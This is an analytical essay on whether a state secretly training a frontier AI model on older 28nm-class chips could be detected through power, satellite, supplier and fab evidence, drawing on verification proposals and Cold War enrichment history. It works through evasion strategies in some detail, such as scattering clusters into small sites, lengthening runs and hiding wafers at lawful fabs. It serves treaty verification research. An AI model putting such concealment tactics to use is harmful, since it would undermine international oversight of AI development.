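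Gas turbines generating 1.7 GW at 40% efficiency would burn nearly 10 million cubic meters of gas a day, about a tenth of the capacity of the Power of Siberia pipeline from Russia to China. A coal plant with the same output would burn around 16,000 tonnes a day, enough to fill two or three long trains. Either fuel supply would be too large to pass off as a warehouse's.

In the United States, the fuel and the output would still leave records. Parshall points out that American plants report their generation every month and grid operators meter the power they send out. If a factory with its own generators diverted a fifth of their output to hidden chips, its production or its exports to the grid would fall short. But a state running a secret project controls those reports, so outsiders would have to estimate the output themselves.

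Photographs can show how many turbines or chimneys a power plant has, and so roughly what its capacity is. Measuring its carbon dioxide emissions can give a better idea of its actual output. Ray Nassar and colleagues, in *Quantifying CO2 Emissions from Individual Power Plants from Space* (2017), used NASA's OCO-2 satellite to measure the plumes of coal-fired plants. Their estimates for American plants were within 1–17% of the daily emissions the owners reported.

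At that accuracy, an analyst who knew the fuel and the plant's efficiency could estimate an output of 1.7 GW to within about 0.3 GW. A coal plant of that size emits around 37,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day and a gas plant about 21,000, so gas gives a weaker signal. OCO-2 measures a strip about 10 kilometers wide and repeats its track every 16 days, so it often misses a given plant, and clouds or unsuitable wind can make a pass unusable. The method doesn't work for hydroelectric or nuclear plants, which emit no carbon dioxide plume.

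Even a perfect estimate of a plant's output would not show where the power went. China has more than a thousand coal-fired power stations, most of them supplying ordinary customers. If a cluster took over the output of an existing one, the chimney would look the same from space as before. The region would have to replace the 1.7 GW, but that would be another small change in a national total that outsiders can't check. Analysts would have a better chance of identifying the load if it were supplied by a new plant with no transmission lines leading away from it, because the power would have to be used on the site.

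## Would a smaller, slower or scattered cluster still stand out?

The estimate of 1.7 GW for a V100 cluster assumes a 10^27 FLOP training run at one site in about 100 days. A state with no commercial rivals could take longer, settle for a smaller model or divide the work among several sites. The table changes one assumption at a time. The results are calculated from the power estimates above and are not published figures.

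| Change to the V100 cluster | Total facility power | Power per site | Electricity for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 GW | 1.7 GW | 4 million MWh |
| One year instead of 100 days | 0.45 GW | 0.45 GW | 4 million MWh |
| Two years instead of 100 days | 0.23 GW | 0.23 GW | 4 million MWh |
| A run the size of GPT-4's | 33 MW | 33 MW | 80,000 MWh |
| 17 sites instead of one | 1.7 GW | 100 MW | 4 million MWh |
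| 170 sites instead of one | 1.7 GW | 10 MW | 4 million MWh |

The size of the training run affects power demand the most. Training at GPT-4's scale instead of GPT-6 Astra's cuts the power needed 50-fold, while extending the run from 100 days to a year cuts it less than fourfold. Splitting the cluster makes each site smaller, but total power stays the same or rises slightly because training across distant sites is somewhat less efficient.

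A GPT-4-sized run spread over a year would take 9 MW, because the reductions in power from a smaller run and a longer schedule multiply. A better chip would also reduce the power needed. A 12nm version of the B200's design, which has not been built, could do the full 10^27 FLOP in a year with about 100 MW.

### How long would a state let a run last?

No known run has lasted a year. In Epoch AI's table of run lengths, GPT-3 took 15 days, GPT-4 took 95 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100. The longest run in the table, at 296 days, trained OpenAI Five, a game-playing system from 2019. That run was about 300 times smaller than GPT-4's. But Epoch AI estimates from 38 frontier language models released since 2020 that training time has grown about 40% a year.

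Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date. Each extra month of training means starting a month earlier, with worse software and worse chips. The best length, in years, is then

length = 1 ÷ ln(yearly gain)

where the yearly gain is the factor by which better software and chips increase what a dollar of training achieves. Epoch AI puts the software gain at 3 and the chip gain at 1.35, for a total of about 4. The formula gives 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

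A state with a fixed manufacturing process would gain less by waiting for better chips. If its chips didn't improve at all, the best run length would rise to 11 months. If an agreement also restricted AI research, so that software improved only 1.5-fold a year, the best length would be two and a half years, and the V100 cluster would need only about 0.18 GW. An agreement that slowed research would therefore make slow, low-power runs more attractive to a violator.

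This is only a rough guide to what anyone would do. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a forum post that tests the model against past runs, reports that two of the model's assumptions are false. Past run lengths fit all but the shortest of the model's limits, but the data do not support its account of how researchers choose run lengths. A government might also choose a run length for reasons unrelated to return on investment.

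Experiments would keep the cluster busy for longer than the final training run alone. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. At that ratio, a 33 MW cluster would need about 1,000 days for a whole program at GPT-4's scale, though a state that copied published methods would probably need far less time.

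### Getting the same ability from less computation

Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this is happening, and the rate could change the power estimate more than anything in the first table.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The highest of these figures is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a halt to advanced AI development. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold from one way of averaging the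 data and 16-fold from another, and the author expects about 20-fold over the next year.

The next table shows how three of these rates would change the V100 cluster if the state only wanted the abilities that a run of 10^27 FLOP gave in late 2026. The run still lasts 100 days.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Power after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the cluster needs 10 MW |
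|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 830 MW | 410 MW | 210 MW | 7.4 years |
| 3-fold | 550 MW | 180 MW | 61 MW | 4.7 years |
| 10-fold | 170 MW | 17 MW | 2 MW | 2.2 years |

A V100 cluster needs about 11 times as much power as a B200 cluster for the same run. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given result 3-fold each year, it would offset that difference in a little over two years. With a 10-fold yearly cut, it would take about one year. The extra visibility of older chips may therefore be temporary.

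The higher rates are somewhat doubtful, because researchers seldom know how much computation a model took, and a trend line fitted to a handful of models can be implausibly steep. Epoch AI's review found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The reviewer also acknowledges that one of his own papers wrongly assumed that every developer's software was equally good, and one critic thinks this assumption could have inflated the paper's growth rate as much as ninefold.

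Small clusters might also gain less than large ones from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. This is somewhat reassuring about dangerous models trained on a few chips, but much less so about a 33 MW cluster. A GPT-4-sized run is about 200 times larger than the largest scale in the study, and the results at that scale were extrapolated from much smaller experiments.

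Better training data can also reduce the computation needed. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Such savings require access to the larger model or its output.

Whether the target falls or rises depends on what the state wants. Frontier training runs have grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a state that wanted to match each year's largest run would need more power every year. Better models don't always come from larger runs, though. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes one exception.

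A safety agreement is meant to prevent models above some level of danger, so a fixed level of ability seems the more relevant target. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that limits on computation would eventually fail if software kept improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks governments wanting to hold back AI for more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research. If those restrictions worked, the first row of the table would be closer to the truth than the last.

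### What observers find at these sizes

Stretching the full-size run to a year wouldn't make the cluster inconspicuous, because it would still take one of the world's larger AI data centers. The one-year V100 cluster would need 0.45 GW of facility power, including about 380 MW of IT power. The fifth-largest site on Epoch AI's list, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, has 473 MW, and the 96 listed sites average 157 MW.

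Published judgments differ on whether clusters the size of the smaller versions would be noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding sites down to about 10 MW. The Federation of American Scientists applies its methods to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that smaller data centers may occupy ordinary buildings without the usual outdoor equipment. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss sites below 100 MW and that these sites together could hold a significant amount of computing power.

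These views conflict less than they seem to. The 10 MW figure is for recognizing a data center in a picture of it, but Epoch AI has to find the site first, so a 33 MW site might be easy to recognize and still hard to find.

A GPT-4-sized training run in 100 days takes about 3,300 H100-equivalents. At this size, the energy penalty can determine whether the cluster exceeds Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold. The cluster would need 5 MW with H100s, which is below the threshold, but 33 MW with V100s, which is well above it. With the hypothetical 12nm chips that use the B200's design, it would need about 7 MW and stay below the threshold. The older process therefore makes a cluster easier to detect mainly when the cluster is small and its chips are mediocre.

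Physical evidence of a cluster weakens quickly below 10 MW. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 1 MW data center uses the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 0.1 MW data center fits in a shipping container. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW worldwide, and millions of ordinary businesses draw similar amounts of power.

They also conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The one-year V100 cluster, at 46,000 H100-equivalents, would fall in the middle of that range. But the range assumes sites of modern chips drawing 10 to 100 MW, and the V100 cluster would draw 450 MW, so the conclusion may not apply to it.

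### A growing industry in the background

A secret cluster would be among many lawful data centers, and in China their number is large and poorly measured. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis report (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), counts more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 operators, with more than 24 GW of total capacity. About 20 GW more has a scheduled opening date, and companies have announced about 30 GW beyond that.

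| V100 cluster | Facility power | Share of China's 24 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP in 100 days | 1.7 GW | 7% |
| 10^27 FLOP in one year | 0.45 GW | 2% |
| GPT-4-sized run in 100 days | 33 MW | 0.14% |

On these figures, the average Chinese facility has a capacity of about 24 MW, so the 33 MW cluster would be an unremarkable size. A 1.7 GW cluster would have about 70 times the average capacity.

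Published estimates of China's total capacity differ 15-fold, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If 24 GW were the highest of them, the lowest would be 1.6 GW, less than the full-size V100 cluster would draw. No one could find a cluster by subtracting the known data centers from a total that uncertain. Much of the industry is hard to study from abroad, so the spread is not evidence of hidden sites. The biggest tenant, ByteDance, is a private company, several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares, and most of the documents are in Chinese. SemiAnalysis, which sells its data, got its total by counting building by building, so patient work can reduce the uncertainty.

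Ongoing construction in China makes a small cluster harder to notice. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW facility in under 12 months, while Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years. Analysts would have less time to notice a small site and more building sites to check. The national grid companies plan to invest over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, so a new power line or substation will not be unusual. Vacancy is also high, so an analyst who knows a building's capacity still doesn't know how much of it is in use.

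Other steady loads also resemble a training cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The well-known AI developers also use only a minority of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's total at the end of 2025, so an AI data center with no famous tenant is not suspicious in itself.

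An agreement that required governments to declare their AI data centers could shrink this background considerably, because analysts could concentrate on new buildings that weren't on the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests checking the design of declared data centers for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at the plants they monitor. Visiting one thousand facilities would be manageable. Ten teams that each inspected two buildings a week would finish in about a year if China let them in, though more buildings would have gone up by then.

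### Do more sites mean more leaks?

The usual objection to scattering a cluster is that every site adds people who know about it. Scher and colleagues list AI researchers, data center operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people who could reveal an undeclared site in interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds suppliers' public statements and private records as possible evidence, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. Sites that train one model together also have to exchange data. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for this traffic, although he thinks a capable opponent might defeat the search.

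A simple formula shows how the risk adds up. If each of N sites has the same chance p of being discovered, and the discoveries are independent, then

chance that at least one is discovered = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each site had a 10% chance of being discovered, 17 sites would give an 83% chance of at least one discovery. If the chance per site fell to 1%, 170 sites would give about the same overall chance. Scattering therefore helps a violator only if the risk at each site falls faster than the number of sites grows. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the actual chance per site.

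For satellite images, p probably stays fairly high until sites get close to 10 MW, so dividing 1.7 GW among 17 sites might increase the overall risk of detection. Sites of about 10 MW would be harder to find individually, but a full-size V100 cluster would need about 170 of them. For human sources, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Total staff would still probably rise, because every site needs its own power connection, cooling and guards.

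In practice, discoveries would not be independent, which could help either side. One supplier's records might expose every site it had served. But if analysts failed to recognize one building as a data center, they would probably miss identical ones elsewhere.

The formula also applies to time, with N as the number of months. A site with a 5% chance of discovery each month would have about a 15% chance of discovery during a 100-day run and a 46% chance during a year-long one. The slower run would draw less power, which should lower the monthly chance, but the staff would have to keep the secret more than three times as long.

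Leaks are more likely to reveal a secret cluster in some countries than in others. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers, because governments would sign such an agreement only if concern about AI were widespread, but Scher and colleagues give interviews only a supplementary role. A state that can imprison people for talking, and that assigns the work to its own security services, might keep a large workforce silent for years, but it would have more trouble hiding whom it recruits. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so rivals might notice if some of them disappeared into a secret program. Splitting the cluster across 170 sites wouldn't change that risk much, since all the sites would be training the same model. The risk would be smaller for a state that only wanted to repeat a GPT-4-sized run with published methods, which no longer requires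 the field's best researchers.

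## Does avoiding fab monitoring only move the evidence elsewhere?

Avoiding fab monitoring doesn't really move the evidence elsewhere. A state that makes its own AI chips has two large sites to hide, a fab and a data center. The fab is still there if the state keeps inspectors out, and the data center draws the same power whether or not inspectors have counted its chips. The important question is whether other countries could do as much with evidence from the data center as with evidence from the fab, and whether they would get it in time.

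### How much would the fab have to make?

The V100's processor measures 815 square millimeters, so a standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 63 of them. If half of them work, the V100 cluster for a 10^27 FLOP run needs

2.6 million chips ÷ (63 × 0.5) = about 80,000 wafers

This wafer count is a calculation from the chip's size, not a published estimate, and the assumption that half the chips work is a guess. If only a quarter worked, the state would need twice as many wafers. The V100's high-bandwidth memory would take roughly another 60,000 wafers from a memory fab.

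A large mature-node fab might process 40,000 wafers a month, so it could make the processors in two months. A production line a tenth of that size would need 20 months. The same training run on H100s takes 167,000 chips of almost the same size, or about 5,000 wafers. Using V100s instead multiplies the wafers by 16 and the data center's power by 7, which leaves more evidence at both the fab and the data center.

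The next table compares the two sites. The fab's figures are round numbers for a large mature-node plant, based on an assumed 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per wafer.

| | Fab | V100 data center |
|---|---|---|
| Work to be done | 80,000 wafers | 10^27 FLOP |
| Time | 2 months of output | 100 days |
| Power | About 55 MW | 1.7 GW |
| Electricity for the work | 80 GWh | 4,000 GWh |
| Scarcest equipment | Lithography machines | The chips themselves |
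| Permanent staff | 1,000 to 2,000 | A few hundred |
| Lawful sites that look similar | Fabs making chips for cars and appliances | Ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines |

The data center draws about 30 times as much power as the fab, so it should be easier to detect with satellites and grid data. The fab is easier to trace through its suppliers, because only a few companies make lithography machines, and the machines need spare parts and specialist engineers for years. Many firms sell the fans and transformers that a data center needs. Tracing suppliers is less useful if the state already owns a lawful fab with the right machines.

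### What would each site prove?

Having a fab or a data center is not a violation in itself. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers three ways to make AI chips secretly: understating a declared fab's output, hiding extra machines inside a declared fab, and building an undeclared fab. Baker suggests detecting understated output with meters on the machines, checks on purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of everything that leaves the plant. The V100 order would take a sixth of a large fab's yearly output, so these checks would probably catch it. Inspectors might also notice the chips because, at 815 square millimeters, they are far larger than most chips for cars and appliances.

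But Baker designed these checks for cutting-edge chips and the fabs that make them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, similarly calls chip production easy to monitor because fewer than two dozen fabs could make chips at 14nm or below, a count that excludes 28nm fabs. If a treaty adopted either scheme without adding older processes, a state could make its accelerators at a 28nm fab that no one inspected. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids this gap by covering 28nm chips.

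An inspector inside a data center could identify the chips as well as one inside a fab. Inspectors would visit a declared fab routinely, but they could enter an undeclared data center only after someone had become suspicious and its government had let them in. Photographs of the site would give them a weak case for entry, because more than 80% of the electricity data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI, according to an estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

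Nuclear inspectors have had this problem for decades. Satellite images can show a building's size, guards and heat, or a roof where snow never settles, but Baker considers such signs only suggestive. Under its standard agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can demand a special inspection of a suspect site, but it rarely does so without credible evidence of a violation. It did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there. Stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, make it politically easier to inspect suspect sites. Evidence from data centers would be of little use unless an AI treaty included a similar right to inspect.

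### When does the warning come?

Fab monitoring gives earlier warning if a state builds a new fab, but it may not if the state uses an existing one. Its supporters often say that the warning comes earlier because a state has to make chips before it can use them. The illustrative schedule below assumes that a fab takes about three years to build and a gigawatt-scale data center about two.

| Months before or after training starts | Event | What outsiders could learn |
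|---|---|---|
| 44 before | Builders clear land for a new fab | Someone is building a large plant |
| 24 before | Builders clear land for the data center | Someone is building a second large plant |
| 18 before | Lithography machines reach the new fab | The state will make chips, and roughly on which process |
| 8 to 4 before | The fab makes the AI chips | Inspectors at the fab could identify the violation |
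| 6 to 0 before | Cooling equipment and substations go up | The site is probably a data center |
| 0 | Training starts and the equipment warms up | The site is running |
| 3 after | Training ends | Little that is visible from outside |

If the chips come from an existing fab, the first and third rows no longer apply, and the data center's building site appears more than a year before the first AI wafer. Satellites could then give the earliest warning, but it would be vague, because cleared ground could become a warehouse, a smelter or a lawful data center. Fab inspectors would know much more several months before training began.

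Late evidence leaves other countries with fewer ways to respond:

- Before the lithography machines arrive, governments can block the sale.
- Before the chips leave the fab, inspectors can seize or seal them.
- Once the chips are in servers, the state can split them up and move them, and they are hard to tell from other computers.
- Once training ends, the model is a set of files. Shavit points out that anyone holding the files could copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics cards.

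Confirming a suspicion also takes time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a demand to switch off the suspect clusters and finally partial penalties. If analysts noticed warm coolers 30 days into a 100-day run, and clarification and an investigation took a month each, inspectors would arrive with ten days left, and a state that answered slowly could finish the run before they came.

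A late warning can still be useful. The United States accused Russia of breaking a treaty on intermediate-range missiles about five years after Russia began developing the banned missile. Five years after the accusation, Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of them, according to Baker, so the United States probably found out before Russia had gained much. Missile programs take years to give a country an advantage, but a training cluster could produce its first dangerous model in months. A year-long run would give other countries more time, and stopping a cluster after its first model would at least prevent it from producing another.

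### How much do the verification proposals expect from power and heat?

None of the five main proposals relies chiefly on finding undeclared data centers. Shavit would record chips as they leave the fab, have them log what they do, and inspect a random sample. He describes searching for data centers as a second layer of assurance, if other signals can reveal them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider this search "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification regime". They think it may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips but still advise monitoring both chips and data centers.

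Wasil and colleagues, the most hopeful about heat, call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because the heat of the chips is difficult to mask. The thermal evidence doesn't support that much confidence, since a cooling system can carry nearly all the heat away in air or water. Wasil and colleagues also concede that methods used from outside a country are limited against determined concealment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* classes satellite and infrared images, along with inspections of suspect sites, as supplements because a hidden site with tight security could escape them. It adds that forcing a violator to hide still has some value. A state that built its data center underwater, for example, might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and someone there might reveal the project.

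Scher and Thiergart's two main arguments are weaker for older chips. They argue that a state could spread training over many sites of 5,000 H100s, each drawing only about 6 MW, or as much as 5,500 American homes. The same computing capacity in V100s would draw about 50 MW per site, which is much harder to disguise. They also argue that monitoring chips is comparatively easy because fewer than 20 fabs make AI chips. However, many more fabs can make 28nm chips. Searching for data centers would therefore add the most to their plan when a program uses mature-node chips, especially if those chips are no better than V100s.

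All five proposals combine several methods. Wasil and colleagues consider no single method foolproof and compare the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Baker counts at least five layers of defense against AI chips at undeclared sites and tentatively considers his system highly reliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be enough on its own if fully implemented, with the others as backup in case it fails.

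A secret fab would get around three of the six layers. Its chips would lack the agreed security features, and inspectors could not attach taps or sensors to chips at an undeclared site. Only the three layers that depend on people and spies would remain. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violator, all six would catch 98% of violators and the remaining three would catch 88%. The real loss could be larger, because a strong security service could silence whistleblowers and coach staff for interviews. Even so, many people would have to keep quiet. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff or those who built the data center.

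Shavit considers a case similar to the mature-node route. He suggests that if violators learned to train large models on consumer chips, governments might have to focus on finding and monitoring data centers. He doesn't estimate how well that would work.

### What happened with uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment is a useful historical test, because it once used so much electricity that foreign analysts could measure a secret plant by its power supply. Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how the CIA did this. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, found a photograph of the control room of the Urals grid in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A diagram of the region's power stations, lines and substations covered the wall, and censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves decoded it in steps:

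1. He recognized a hydroelectric station from the way its power lines connected, which matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal.
2. He identified other stations by counting their generators and comparing the numbers with what a British delegation had seen in 1957.
3. He read that a line supposedly leading to Sverdlovsk was 102 miles long, measured that distance on a map, and arrived at the gaseous diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk instead.
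4. He calculated how much power the lines and generating stations could be delivering to the plant.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, using more than 100 Soviet publications, reports from returning prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the pictures showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high.

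This is strong evidence that a foreign agency can measure a gigawatt load without access to the meters, but weaker evidence that it could find one, because Reeves was studying sites that the CIA already knew of or suspected. The Soviet Union had built its nuclear cities in dense forest and left them off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*. The estimate also came late, since construction of the enrichment plant's city had begun by 1947 and the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949.

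Electricity also revealed little about a site's purpose. Reeves estimated that a complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW, but he couldn't say what it did. It made and stored nuclear weapons. *Mission to Birch Woods*, a CIA history of the U-2 flights over Soviet atomic sites, says that analysts needed months to interpret even a good photograph, because Soviet engineers had designed their own plants instead of copying American ones. Analysts who know only Nvidia's clusters could have the same trouble with a home-made one.

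Two things made Reeves's work easier than a search for a training cluster would be now. The Urals grid of the 1950s was small enough for one man to reconstruct, whereas 1.7 GW is 0.15% of China's average electricity output today. A diffusion plant's output is also directly proportional to the power it uses, so the CIA could estimate enriched uranium production from power use. For AI chips, the computing done per watt can differ 27-fold between designs made on nearly the same process.

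Later plants used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes and need roughly one fiftieth of the electricity of diffusion. They could match the output of the 1,000 MW plant with about 20 MW, and a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year might need well under 1 MW. Such a plant's electricity supply no longer revealed it, nor did the warm roofs that Zhang and von Hippel had proposed to watch at diffusion plants.

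Baker finds that the IAEA learned of undeclared nuclear facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies. According to press reports, Iran declared its underground centrifuge plant at Fordow only after it discovered that Western agencies knew about the site. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors continuously monitored the places where Iran made centrifuges. This is the nuclear equivalent of monitoring fabs, and negotiators wanted it even though inspectors were already visiting the enrichment plants.

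A state that turns to mature-node chips moves in the opposite direction, from efficient machines to power-hungry ones, so the history supports the claim that the data center would expose the state. But the state could regain efficiency without a newer fab by designing better chips or using better algorithms. The computation needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, whereas physics fixes the amount of enrichment work needed for a bomb. A finished training run also leaves no residue like the uranium traces that inspectors can find years after enrichment.

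The parallel with nuclear inspections is also imperfect for manufacturing, which is easier to monitor for chips than for centrifuges. A state can make centrifuges in ordinary-looking workshops, but it can't make modern accelerators without a fab full of specialized machines. AI inspectors would therefore lose more by giving up fab monitoring than nuclear inspectors would by giving up the monitoring of centrifuge workshops.

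### Large programs and small ones

For a full-size V100 cluster, the claim is about half right. A 1.7 GW site is a much larger physical target than the fab that made its chips, and an intelligence agency that searched the whole country would have a good chance of finding it during construction. But the state would still gain something by avoiding fab inspectors. Other countries would have to act on a suspicion that its government could dispute, and the training run might finish while they were still arguing and watching by satellite. If they had the right to inspect suspect sites at short notice, they could recover most of what they lost when the state avoided fab monitoring.

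For a small program, avoiding fab monitoring mostly does not move the evidence elsewhere. A GPT-4-sized training run lasting 100 days needs about 53,000 V100s, which take about 1,700 wafers to make. A large fab produces that many wafers in little more than a day, and the state could write them off as scrap because they are only about 0.35% of the fab's yearly output. The data center's 33 MW power draw would not stand out among commercial sites either.

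The state would do badly to build a secret fab just for those wafers. Even a small fab needs at least one machine for every step of the process, so it could easily be more conspicuous than the data center. Using a lawful fab would be much safer for the state. Inspectors who only counted wafers would probably miss the chips, so they would have to check what each production run prints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes an interviewee with manufacturing experience, who said that many people in a chip company would normally know about a change to a chip's design because it needs several layers of approval. The approval records and what those employees know may be the best evidence a small program leaves, and other countries can get it only if the treaty lets inspectors into mature-node fabs.
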